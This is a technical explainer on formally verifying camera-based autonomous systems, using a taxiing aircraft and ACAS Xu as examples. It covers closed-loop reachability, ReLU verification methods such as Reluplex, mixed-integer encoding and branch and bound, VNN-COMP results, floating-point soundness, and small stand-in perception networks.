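# Small networks and GAN-generated images as stand-ins for learned perception in formal verification

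## Why a camera makes formal verification hard

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2020) describes the usual procedure. A verifier, the program that searches for the proof, takes in a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to prove. It returns "yes" or "no", and typically supplies a counterexample with a "no", which is a run in which the system violates the property. Hardware designers use such tools routinely, and programmers use them to find bugs and security holes.

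This procedure is hard to apply to vehicles that steer by camera. They contain a neural network that is too large for most verifiers, and their surroundings affect them through images, which nobody knows how to model in full. Researchers have therefore mostly proved things about a substitute for some part of the vehicle. The value of such a proof depends on which part the substitute replaces.

### The closed loop

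Consider an aircraft that taxis along a runway with a camera on its wing. Its *state* is the few numbers that describe its situation, such as its distance from the centreline and its heading. A neural network, called the *perception network*, estimates the state from the camera's image. A control law, often a one-line formula, turns the estimate into a steering command. The dynamics, meaning the equations of motion, then give the next state, and the camera produces the next image. This cycle is called the *closed loop*. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same division into sensor, perception, controller and dynamics to survey the field.

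Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, write one turn of the loop as a single equation:

x' = D(x, C(P(x, e)))

Here x is the current state, x' is the next state, P is the camera and D is the dynamics. C is the *image-based controller*, which turns images into commands. In the aircraft, it is the perception network followed by the control law, while in some other vehicles one network does both jobs. The symbol e stands for everything in the scene that the state leaves out, such as the height of the sun, the clouds, the wear on the paint and how far down the runway the aircraft has rolled. It can change from one step to the next.

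Most of the difficulty comes from P and e. If the controller received the true state directly, P(x, e) would be x, and the equation would reduce to x' = D(x, C(x)). *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) treats this as the special case in which the sensor is the identity map. The verification literature has concentrated on this case.

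### The taxiing aircraft

One small problem, steering a taxiing aircraft from camera images, recurs throughout this literature. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) uses the flight simulator X-Plane 11 to simulate a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan taxiing at Grant County International Airport. Later work reuses the form of the problem given in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021).

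The state consists of the crosstrack position p, which is the distance from the centreline with a sign for the side, and the heading error θ, the angle between the aircraft's heading and the direction of the runway. The aircraft rolls at a constant speed v of 5 m/s, and its wheelbase L, the distance between front and back wheels, is 5 m. Over a short time step Δt the state changes as follows:

p' = p + v Δt sin θ

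θ' = θ + (v/L) Δt tan φ

The first equation adds the sideways part of the distance rolled. In the second, φ is the steering angle, and a larger angle or a shorter wheelbase makes the aircraft turn faster. The control law is

φ = −0.74 p − 0.44 θ

with the perception network's estimates in place of the true p and θ. Cai and colleagues use a time step of 0.05 s and recompute the steering angle once a second, so each command lasts for 20 steps. The safety property is that the aircraft stays on the runway: |p| must never exceed 10 m.

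The paper gives no units for φ. Katz and her co-authors sample their states in metres and degrees, and the code from an earlier course project, Katz, Corso and Strong's *CS236G_VerifyGAN*, labels its images in the same units. Akinwande and colleagues, however, list the heading error in radians next to the same two gains. Those gains only make sense in degrees. At the corner of the region that the analyses cover, 11 m from the centreline with a heading error of 30°, the control law gives a steering angle of about 21°. If the output were in radians, an aircraft 10 m from the centreline would get a steering angle of 7.4 radians, which is more than a full turn. The original analysis also depends on tan φ rising steadily with φ, which it would not do over that range. Even with degrees, the term with tan φ is in radians and has to be converted to degrees before it is added to θ.

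For example, an aircraft 3 m from the centreline and parallel to it gets the steering command φ = −0.74 × 3, or about −2.2°. In the second before the next image arrives, its heading turns about 2.2° towards the centreline and it moves inwards by about 9 cm.

### What a proof adds to simulation

A simulation follows one starting state through one sequence of scenes. Julian and colleagues ran 400 of them with their own controller for this aircraft, under four cloud conditions, starting up to 5 m off the centreline and up to 20° off its direction. After 20 seconds, the aircraft was within 1.015 m of the centreline in every run. They then searched for the most likely sequence of small image disturbances that would cause a failure. Changing each pixel by at most 0.028, on a scale from 0 to 1, was enough to take the aircraft more than 10 m off the centreline in 26 steps. Random disturbances never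 pushed it more than 5 m off, even with a larger limit of 0.035.

A proof covers a whole set of starting states and every sequence of scenes from a stated set. The *reachable set* for step k contains every state the system can be in after k steps, from any allowed start and under any allowed values of e along the way. The allowed starts might be, for instance, all states within 9 m of the centreline and 10° of its direction. The aircraft is safe over the period examined if no reachable set in that period contains a state with |p| above 10 m.

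Computing these sets exactly is usually infeasible. Chen and Sankaranarayanan point out in *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems* that continuous states can by themselves make the problem undecidable, meaning no algorithm can settle every instance of it. Verifiers therefore compute an *over-approximation*, a set that contains the true one and may be larger. If the larger set stays on the runway, so does the true one. If the larger set crosses the edge, the result is inconclusive. For example, if the aircraft can get at most 8 m out but the computed set extends to 10.5 m, the aircraft is safe but the computation fails to show it.

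A verifier is *sound* if it never declares a false property proved, and *complete* if, given enough time, it either proves a property or finds a counterexample. Over-approximation keeps a verifier sound but makes it incomplete, unless a further step tightens the sets that are too large. In practice, a set of starting states can have one of three results, which *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) labels satisfying, violating and unknown.

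However, a sound verifier proves its result only for the modeled D, C and P and the allowed values of e.

### A large network and a missing definition

The size of the perception network is the more familiar obstacle. In 2020 Seshia and colleagues used networks with up to 60 million parameters for an emergency braking example, with colour images of 1000 × 600 pixels as input. Mitra and colleagues put the largest perception networks at billions of parameters. By comparison, Cai and colleagues note that the controllers in a 2023 competition for verifying neural network control systems generally had a few dozen neurons and at most six layers. This is a difference of degree, which faster verifiers and smaller images both reduce. The taxiing problem, for example, shrinks each camera frame from 200 × 360 colour pixels to 8 × 16 grey ones, which leaves the perception network with 128 inputs.

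The other obstacle is defining which images can occur at each state, and unlimited computing speed would not remove it. A verifier needs this set, all P(x, e) as e varies, to compute a reachable set. The phrase "all images of a runway seen from 3 m left of centre" is easy to understand but has no mathematical definition. Katz and colleagues run into the same difficulty with "all images in pixel space that look like a runway". For a car, the images at a given distance from the vehicle ahead depend on what that vehicle looks like, the weather and whatever else is on the road. Simple scenes allow a geometric description of the camera, but there is no general formula. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the map from state and surroundings to image as an unknown function, and concludes that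 nobody can verify the real system's reachable states directly.

Allowing every possible image would avoid the definition, but the proof would almost certainly fail. This set is well defined and contains all the real images, so a proof that used it would be sound. But with 128 pixels free to take any value, some pattern will make the perception network report that an aircraft at the left edge is at the right edge, and the control law will steer it off the runway. Seshia and his co-authors describe the general problem, in which an environment model that includes far too many behaviours overwhelms the user with spurious bug reports.

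At the opposite extreme, a collection of labelled images could serve as the definition, as it routinely does in machine learning. The training set in the *CS236G_VerifyGAN* repository has 51,463 runway images, and a computer can quickly check the perception network on all of them. But this tests the network only at those points, leaving unchecked the images in between and those from times when nobody was recording.

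### Why small pixel noise does not fill the gap

There is a compromise between these extremes, and verifiers handle it well. Start from a real image o and allow every image close to it. A network f with a single output is *locally robust* at o if

|f(o + n) − f(o)| < ε whenever every entry of n is smaller than δ in size

where n is the noise added to the pixels, δ limits the noise and ε limits the change in the output. Julian and colleagues give this definition, and they also explain why it does not settle the safety of a vehicle. It concerns one image and one output, whereas a vehicle fails over many steps. In one of the failures they found, the disturbances made the aircraft swing across the centreline like a pendulum, a little further each time, until it left the taxiway. A bound on the error at a single image does not rule this out unless someone carries it through the dynamics.

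The definition also requires only that the network's outputs for nearby images be similar, not correct. A network that gives the same position for all images near o is locally robust at o, even if that position is 4 m from the aircraft's true position.

Defining which images lie near o is also hard. Real taxiways have skid marks, puddles and spots of paint. A skid mark changes a few pixels by a lot, and a cloud over the sun changes nearly all of them together, so neither fits within a small δ. Raising δ until a black skid mark fits would let every pixel change that much independently, which causes the same problem as allowing all images.

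Tests of a larger taxiing system show how much this omission can matter. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system, in the X-Plane simulator. They varied the time of day, clouds, rain and starting position over more than 4,000 runs. The aircraft was supposed to come within 1.5 m of the centreline in 10 seconds and stay there, but it did so in only 55.2% of runs. It left the runway in 9.1%.

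Ordinary features of an airfield caused the failures. TaxiNet did badly in the dim light of early morning and veered off where a crossing runway obscured the markings. On clear afternoons its performance fluctuated as the aircraft's own shadow moved across the picture, and the fluctuations disappeared when the researchers switched off shadows in the simulator. They had also tried adding a tyre mark to the runway, which one would expect to cause trouble, but dropped it because its effect was negligible. So it is hard to guess beforehand which parts of e matter, and a verifier that considers only pixel noise leaves out the ones that mattered here. When the researchers gave the controller the true position and heading in place of the network's estimates, every failing case they retested met the requirement, which showed that those failures had come from perception.

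Researchers replace both obstacles to verification, the large perception network and the camera. They verify a smaller perception network that a verifier can handle, and they model the camera with a generative network that renders an image from the state and usually a few extra inputs. At first this generator was a GAN, which learns from example images to produce realistic new ones. "All images at this state" then means all the images that the generator can produce for that state.

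## How a complete verifier settles a question about a small network

Both substitutes give the verifier the same kind of question about one neural network, which may be a small perception network or an image generator joined to a controller. The question is whether the network's output avoids a set Y of forbidden outputs for every input in a box X, which gives each input variable a range of values. The verifier searches X for an input whose output lies in Y. It either finds one, which is a counterexample, or shows that none exists, which proves that the property holds for all of X.

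A network with one input and two hidden units is enough to show how the main methods work:

h(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the function max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Suppose x ranges from −1 to 1 and the task is to prove that h never exceeds 0.6. A graph of h shows that this is true, because the output is 0 up to x = 0, then rises with x until it reaches 0.5 and stays there. But nobody can draw the graph of a network with hundreds of units and several inputs, so a verifier has to work from the formula.

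### Two cases for every unit

Each hidden unit in a ReLU network computes z, a weighted sum of the previous layer's values plus a constant, and outputs ReLU(z). If z is positive, the unit is active and outputs z. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0. Both cases are linear, so once a verifier has fixed the case for every unit, the whole network reduces to one linear formula. The question then becomes a linear program, which here means checking whether a list of linear equations and inequalities has a solution. Standard software does this quickly.

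The trouble is the number of combinations. Simple bounds often show that a unit is always active or always inactive for inputs in X, so it needs no case split. The other units are undecided, and n undecided units give up to 2^n linear programs. In the example, both units are undecided because x ranges from −1 to 1 and x − 0.5 ranges from −1.5 to 0.5. That gives four combinations, one of which cannot occur because x would have to be both below 0 and above 0.5. With 300 undecided units, there would be about 2 × 10^90 combinations. Practical methods differ mainly in how they avoid checking most of them.

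### Reluplex: repair first, split later

The simplex method is the classic algorithm for linear programs. It gives every variable a value so that all the equations hold, although some values may lie outside their allowed ranges. It then moves the out-of-range variables back into range one at a time, adjusting others to keep the equations true. It stops when every variable is in range, or when an out-of-range variable cannot be moved back, which proves that there is no solution.

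Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, extended this method to ReLU networks. (The first author is Guy Katz, not the Sydney Katz who led the work on the taxiing aircraft.) Reluplex represents each unit by two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and lets the two disagree for a while. It repairs a disagreement in the same way as a value that is out of range. The paper's own example is a network that computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The question is whether some x between 0 and 1 gives an output between 0.5 and 1. All variables start at 0, and the search goes as follows:

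1. The output is too small, so it goes up to 0.5.
2. The output is the sum of the two units' outputs, so the first unit's output goes up to 0.5 as well.
3. That unit's input is still 0, which does not fit an output of 0.5, so the input goes up to 0.5.
4. The unit's input is x, so x becomes 0.5.
5. The second unit's input is −x, so it becomes −0.5. Its output is 0, as it should be.

Everything now agrees, and x = 0.5 is the answer. The search never had to choose a case for either unit.

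Repairs can also repeat in a loop. Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each unit and splits on a unit when the count reaches five, solving the problem once with the unit active and once with it inactive. For h, Reluplex searches for an x with h(x) above 0.6, and two splits are enough to show that none exists. If x is at most 0, the first unit outputs 0 and h cannot be positive. If x is positive and the second unit is inactive, h equals x, which is at most 0.5. If both units are active, h is x − (x − 0.5), which is 0.5.

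Splits also narrow the ranges of other variables, which can decide further units without splitting them. In their experiments, Katz, Barrett and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the units decided the rest.

### Mixed-integer encoding

General optimisation software can do the case splits itself, given a suitable description of the network. Akinwande and colleagues credit the usual encoding to a 2019 paper by Tjeng and co-authors. Take an undecided unit with output y, whose input z lies between l and u. The encoding adds a variable δ that must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

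y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ uδ, y ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

If δ is 1, the second and fourth inequalities force y to equal z. If δ is 0, the first and third force y to be 0. So δ records which case applies, and the encoding is exact. The result is a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers.

A solver typically starts by letting every δ take any value between 0 and 1. The inequalities then allow y to be anything from the true ReLU value up to a straight line:

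y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

In a plot of y against z, the allowed points form a triangle, so this step is known as the triangle relaxation. In the example, l is −1 and u is 1 for the first unit, so its output can be at most (x + 1)/2. The second unit's output is at least 0 and at least x − 0.5. These limits allow h to reach 0.75, at x = 0.5, where the relaxed first unit outputs 0.75 although the real one would output 0.5. The relaxation is therefore too loose to prove the bound of 0.6. The solver can split on the first unit, because its δ in the relaxed solution is 0.75 rather than 0 or 1. This one split completes the proof, since h is at most 0 when δ = 0, and when δ = 1 the first unit's output is x and h is at most 0.5.

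The encoding works much better with tight values for l and u. If the solver had only the bounds −10 and 10 for the first unit, the relaxation would allow that unit an output of 5.25 at x = 0.5. In 2017, Katz, Barrett and colleagues gave Gurobi, a commercial solver of this kind, eight simple questions about their networks. It answered three in about a second each and timed out after four hours on the other five. The team found from its logs that it timed out whenever a question required case splits. Reluplex answered all eight, and the slowest took 93 seconds.

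### Linear relaxation with branch and bound

The leading verifiers now rely on bounds that take less computation, and they compute many of them. Interval arithmetic produces the ones that take the least. Since ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and ReLU(x − 0.5) lies between 0 and 0.5, h is at most 1 − 0 = 1. Interval arithmetic misses that h cannot reach 1, because it ignores that both units have the same input, and x would have to be 1 for the first unit and at most 0.5 for the second.

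Linear relaxation keeps this connection. It encloses each undecided unit between two straight lines, and combines the lines into a single bound on the output that is linear in the input. The upper line is the top side of the triangle. The lower line can be αz for any α between 0 and 1, because ReLU(z) is never below αz. For the example this gives

h(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 − α(x − 0.5)

The right-hand side is a straight line in x, so it is largest at one end of x's range. The bound is 1 with α = 0 and 1.5 with α = 1. With α = 0.5 the terms in x cancel and the bound is 0.75, which is as good as the full triangle relaxation but doesn't require solving a linear program. Every α from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so a verifier can search for a good α by gradient steps, much as in training a network, and can stop at any point and still be sound.

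If the best bound is still too loose, the verifier splits the problem into two parts, bounds each part, and keeps splitting any part whose bound is too loose. This method is called *branch and bound*. Splitting h on its first unit gives one part with x below 0, where h is at most 0. In the other part, x runs from 0 to 1 and the bound is x − α(x − 0.5), which is 0.5 for α = 1. Both bounds are below 0.6, which proves the property. The best α has changed from 0.5 to 1, so it helps to tune the slopes again after a split. Branch and bound also works for false properties. If the task were to prove that h is at most 0.4, no split would bring the bound low enough, but trying a few inputs would soon find x = 0.7, where h is 0.5.

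The verifier α,β-CROWN combines these steps. It won VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, in 2025 and 2026. Its developers describe it in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The α in the name stands for the tunable slopes, and the β for multipliers that bring the conditions from earlier splits, such as x ≥ 0, into the bound. The tool runs on graphics processors, adds further inequalities to tighten the bounds, and for smaller networks can pass its bounds to a mixed-integer solver as l and u.

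### Splitting inputs or splitting units

In the example, splitting on the first unit also cuts the input range in half, because that unit's input is x itself. In larger networks, splitting on an input cuts the box straight across, while splitting on a unit divides X along the boundary where that unit switches on, which may be slanted or bent.

Splitting inputs works best when there are few of them. Halving every range once turns a box with 5 inputs into 32 smaller boxes, but a box with 128 pixels into about 3 × 10^38. Each input split can tighten the bounds on many units at once, while a unit split settles one unit directly. Input splits also work for smooth functions such as tanh, which do not have two linear cases. According to the tool descriptions that Ladner and colleagues include, the French verifier PyRAT splits inputs on smaller networks and problems and splits ReLU units on larger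 networks. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, splits both at the same time.

Having few inputs also limits how many combinations of cases can occur. In a single layer of 300 ReLU units with two inputs, each unit switches between on and off across a straight line in the plane of inputs. 300 lines divide a plane into at most 45,151 regions, far fewer than the 2^300 conceivable on/off combinations. Further layers can add many more regions, but a network whose inputs are a vehicle's state and a couple of other numbers can still be much easier to verify than its size suggests.

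Input splitting works poorly when a property is only just true. Suppose a verifier uses only interval arithmetic and input splits on h. It quickly settles the ranges from −1 to 0 and from 0 to 0.5. Between 0.5 and 1, however, a piece of width w gives the bound 0.5 + w, so no piece may be wider than 0.1. Repeated halving produces eight pieces there and ten in total, whereas linear relaxation needed two. The verifier could never prove that h is at most 0.5, which is also true, because no width above zero would be small enough. Unit splitting, by contrast, always finishes, because after at most n splits in a row every unit is decided and a linear program gives the exact answer.

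*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes Clip-and-Verify, an addition to α,β-CROWN that reduces the number of parts for both kinds of split. It removes the regions of a part that the bounds already prove safe and uses what remains to tighten the bounds on inner layers. On one family of questions about the stability of neural network controllers, it cut both the problem size and the running time by more than half.

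### Forty-five networks for avoiding collisions

The best-known early test case for these methods is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn when another aircraft comes near. Katz, Barrett and colleagues studied a prototype while the system was still in development. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about whether it would fit in the memory of certified avionics hardware. Researchers therefore explored replacing the table with 45 neural networks that together take up less than 3 MB.

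Seven quantities describe an encounter: the distance to the intruder, the direction to it, its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. The developers chose a fixed set of values for the last two and made one network for each combination, so every network has five inputs. Each network has a total of 300 ReLU units in six hidden layers, and its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", a weak turn to either side (1.5° per second) and a strong turn to either side (3° per second). The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

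An earlier certification method had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Reluplex could instead cover whole ranges of encounters. The table shows its results on ten properties and its total time over all the networks for which it gave an answer.

| Property | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | proved for 41 networks, timeout for 4 | 110 hours |
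| 2. Similar situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | proved for 1 network, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| 3 and 4. Intruder directly ahead: the advice is never "clear of conflict" | both proved for 42 networks | 8 and 3.5 hours |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: the advice is "strong right" | proved for 1 network | 5 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: the advice is never a strong turn | timeout for 1 network | – |
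| 8. Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left": the advice is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | false for 1 network | 11 hours |
| 6, 9 and 10. Consistent advice in three other regions | each proved for 1 network | 50, 28 and 5.5 hours |

Properties 2 and 8 were false. The researchers judged the failures of property 2 acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. The counterexample to property 8 revealed a discrepancy between the network and the original table. Simulations had already suggested this discrepancy, and the researchers planned to remove it by retraining.

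Property 1 needed about 1.5 million case splits, or about 37,000 per network. This is a tiny fraction of 2^300, but the work still took an average of 2.7 hours per network. Proof time depended on the size of the box as well as the size of the network. In a separate test, Reluplex checked whether the advice stays the same when every input changes by at most δ. For one starting point, the proof took 6 seconds with δ = 0.01 and four hours with δ = 0.1.

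The inputs to the ACAS Xu networks are physical quantities rather than images, so "the intruder is directly ahead" translates into ranges of angles and distances, which form a box that a verifier can use. The study showed that a verifier could handle a realistic network with 300 units, but it did not have to address the lack of a definition for the images a camera can produce. The properties it checked also concern only one piece of advice at a time. Katz, Barrett and colleagues left for later the question of whether following the advice prevents a collision, which requires analyzing the closed loop.

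### Why some small networks stay hard

Katz, Barrett and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a proposed solution is quick to check, and here we can check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it. An NP-complete problem is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP.

The proof of hardness turns the logic problem 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with three true-or-false entries, and the question is whether some choice of the variables makes every clause true. Write 1 for true, 0 for false, and 1 − x for "not x". One ReLU unit can then test a clause with the entries q1, q2 and q3:

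y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3)

This is 1 if at least one entry is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The network adds up the results, and the verification question is whether the sum can equal the number of clauses.

The network's inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, so the construction must also exclude everything except 0 and 1. The formula printed in the paper for this step also allows x = 0.5, but this is easy to fix. For x between 0 and 1, x − ReLU(2x − 1) is the smaller of x and 1 − x, so requiring it to be 0 leaves only x = 0 and x = 1. A fast algorithm for verifying every ReLU network would therefore solve 3-SAT and every other problem in NP quickly.

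NP-completeness does not determine how slow the worst case must be. Stronger claims, such as that the time must grow exponentially with the number of units, used to rest on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT needs exponential time. In October 2026 OpenAI released a machine-checked refutation of the hypothesis. Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic also published a refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Lower bounds that assumed the hypothesis have lost that support, but the NP-completeness result never used it and still stands. A faster 3-SAT algorithm does not automatically give a faster verifier, because the network question must first be translated into 3-SAT, and that translation can enlarge the problem enough to cancel the gain.

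### What verifiers could settle in 2026

Thirteen tools took part in VNN-COMP 2026. The organisers ran them on rented cloud machines of equal cost, with a time limit for each question. In the main track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions, or 94%. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

ACAS Xu has become easy to verify. The competition has 186 questions about it, covering properties 1 to 4 for all 45 networks and each of the other properties for one network. Three tools answered every question within the limit of 116 seconds each, finding that the property held in 139 cases and failed in 47. This settled property 7 and the four networks on which Reluplex had timed out. PyRAT took less than three seconds on nearly every question, although part of the gain over 2017 comes from faster hardware.

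These are the results of α,β-CROWN on five of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues report:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| cGAN (generated images of a car ahead) | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| VGGNet16 (image classifier) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-100 (image classifiers) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
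| ViT (small vision transformers) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The vision transformers are among the smaller networks in the competition, yet α,β-CROWN left more than a third of the questions about them unresolved. Transformers contain operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU. A filter had also removed the easy questions. For ReLU networks, difficulty depends mostly on how many units the box X leaves undecided and how much those units affect the output, so even a very large network can be easy to verify if X is small enough.

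The cGAN benchmark is the closest of the five to a substitute camera. A conditional GAN (cGAN) produces an image to match a given label, which here is a distance. The generator takes that distance and four noise values, and produces a picture of a vehicle that far ahead. A second network then estimates the distance from the picture. Each property sets small ranges for the distance and the noise, and requires the estimate to stay within a slightly wider range around the requested distance. Both α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved 8 of the 21 properties and found counterexamples to 12. A counterexample shows that the two networks disagree about the distance, but not which of them is wrong. In a related benchmark, nine tools settled all 60 questions about the taxiing aircraft's image generator joined to its controller.

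### Rounding errors and checkable proofs

A method that is complete in theory can still give wrong answers on a computer. Computers usually store numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds off the rest, so the order of additions can change the result. In the common 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. If the last layer of a network adds these three numbers, whether the property "the output is at most 0.6" holds depends on the order in which it adds them.

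Reluplex uses floating-point numbers because exact arithmetic would have made it at least ten times slower. To limit rounding error, it measures the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilds the equations if the error exceeds one millionth. The Reluplex paper notes that this increases confidence but does not guarantee soundness.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point error is a practical danger. For an already trained network, they efficiently found inputs that contradict a complete verifier's claims of robustness. They also constructed networks that cause an incomplete verifier to give wrong results. An attacker could exploit these errors, so users cannot dismiss them as rare accidents.

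A verifier can account for rounding error by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the computed range always contains the exact one. PyRAT's developers say their tool is sound for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor, but they don't say the same for graphics processors, which the tool also uses for large networks.

The competition has also tightened its checks. In earlier years a counterexample counted even if it broke the conditions of the question by a small tolerance, so two tools could give opposite answers and both be marked correct. Since 2026 the input must satisfy the conditions exactly, and the organisers run the network on it themselves. If the output meets the conditions only to within 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample no longer refutes another tool's proof. A tool earns 10 points for a right answer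 and loses 150 for a wrong one.

This catches a false proof only if someone finds a counterexample. On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT declared all 200 properties true, and no other tool refuted any of them. ACT may be right, but the benchmark's designers had removed the properties for which an attack found a counterexample, so a program that always answered "true" would have received the same score. The SoundnessBench benchmark addresses this by including hidden counterexamples that standard attacks rarely find. The judges penalised NeuralSAT, a verifier from George Mason University, for eight answers on that benchmark and α,β-CROWN for one.

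A more thorough solution is for the verifier to write out its proof, so that a small, separate program can check it in exact arithmetic. The proof for h takes two lines. If x is at most 0, the first unit outputs 0 and the second at least 0, so h is at most 0. If x is at least 0, the first unit outputs x and the second at least x − 0.5, so h is at most 0.5. The checker only has to confirm that the two cases cover every x and that the sums are right, regardless of how the verifier chose the split. Proofs for larger networks are difficult because they are long. With 37,000 splits per network, a written proof of property 1 for ACAS Xu would have had tens of thousands of cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues listed such proofs as future work in 2017. Ladner and colleagues cite several newer methods for producing them, and describe requiring every tool to supply one when it declares a property true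 as a long-term goal.

Even a checked proof usually applies to a network that computes with exact numbers. The network on board the vehicle rounds, and its results can depend on the processor and the order in which it adds numbers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that existing sound verifiers therefore pursue the wrong goal, since a bound on the exact network need not hold for the deployed one. A margin can solve this problem if someone has bounded the rounding error on the actual hardware. For example, if rounding never changes the output by more than 0.001, a proof that the exact network stays below 0.599 shows that the deployed one stays below 0.6.

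## Small networks that stand in for a large perception network

A *stand-in network* is a small network that takes the place of a large perception network in a proof. It may read the true state, a heavily reduced image or a simpler sensor than a camera, or may learn to imitate the large network. The proof holds for the small network, and how far it applies to the large one depends on how closely the two agree.

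### A controller that reads the true state

The simplest substitution removes the camera and the perception network and gives the controller the true state. For the taxiing aircraft, this leaves two inputs instead of 128. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* describes how a verifier can divide the range of positions and headings into small boxes, find the possible steering angles in each box, and work out where the aircraft can go next.

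Such a proof assumes that perception is exact. Mitra and colleagues note that the closed-loop proofs for low-dimensional sensor readings apply when there is no sensor noise. In the TaxiNet tests by Fremont and colleagues, all the failures they retested came from perception, so a proof that assumes exact perception could succeed for the controller they tested without revealing any of those failures.

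The proof is still a useful first check. If a controller fails even with the true state, better perception is unlikely to save it.

### How a bounded mismatch carries a proof over

Perception does not have to be exact if its errors have a known limit. Suppose the small controller gives the command K(x) at state x, while the large one gives C(P(x, e)), which also depends on the scene e. A proof about the small controller can cover the large one if

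|C(P(x, e)) − K(x)| ≤ ε

for every reachable state x and every allowed e. The verifier first finds an interval from a to b that contains K(x) for all states in a box. The large controller's command must then lie between a − ε and b + ε. The verifier uses this wider interval to compute the next set of states, which therefore contains every state that the large controller can lead to. It repeats the step from the new set until the end of the period.

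As an example, the small controller for the taxiing aircraft could be the control law applied to the true state, with ε = 0.5°. For positions from 3 to 3.1 m and heading errors from 0° to 1°, it steers between −2.73° and −2.22°, so the large controller may steer between −3.23° and −1.72°. The heading changes each second by roughly the steering angle, so after one second the heading error lies between −3.24° and −0.72°. If the two controllers agreed exactly, it would lie between −2.74° and −1.22°.

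Steering errors don't build up without limit, because the controller steers back towards the centreline. If the large controller always steers 0.5° too far to one side, the aircraft settles 0.5/0.74, or about 0.68 m, from the centreline, where the control law cancels the error. This offset is harmless because the runway's edge is 10 m away.

The same argument covers perception errors. If the perception network is wrong by at most 0.3 m in position and 0.6° in heading, the steering angle is wrong by at most 0.74 × 0.3 + 0.44 × 0.6, or 0.49°.

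ε is hard to find. The bound has to hold throughout the widened sets, which can include states that the small controller alone would never reach. It also has to hold for every scene, and nobody can compute a maximum over a set of images that they cannot define. In practice, researchers estimate ε from sample images, so the guarantee is statistical and holds with some probability for situations like those in the sample.

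### TaxiNet and a network with 32 units

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) describes Boeing's full-size TaxiNet, a perception network for taxiing. To make verification easier, Julian and colleagues designed a tiny network for the same problem, using as few ReLU units as they could while keeping its estimates accurate.

| | TaxiNet | Tiny taxiing network |
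|---|---|---|
| Input | 360 × 200 colour pixels (216,000 numbers) | 8 × 16 grey pixels (128 numbers) |
| Structure | 24 layers, including five convolutional layers and dense layers of 100, 50 and 10 units | one convolutional layer of 16 units and two dense layers of 8 |
| Units | ELU in the dense layers | ReLU |
| Accuracy | average error of 1.185 m and 7.86° on 11,108 images | average distance of 0.287 m from the centreline after 20 seconds, in 400 simulations |

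A convolutional layer applies the same filters to different parts of an image. In the tiny network, each of the eight filters covers 8 × 8 pixels and is applied once to the left half of the picture and once to the right. The layer sizes imply only 746 weights and biases. TaxiNet is harder to verify because it is larger and because its ELU units follow a curve for negative inputs, so they do not split into two linear cases. Păsăreanu and colleagues give the ELU units as one reason they could not use off-the-shelf checks on TaxiNet.

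Julian and colleagues shrink each camera frame in four steps:

1. They crop out the sky and the aircraft's nose.
2. They resize the rest to 128 × 256 pixels and convert it to grey.
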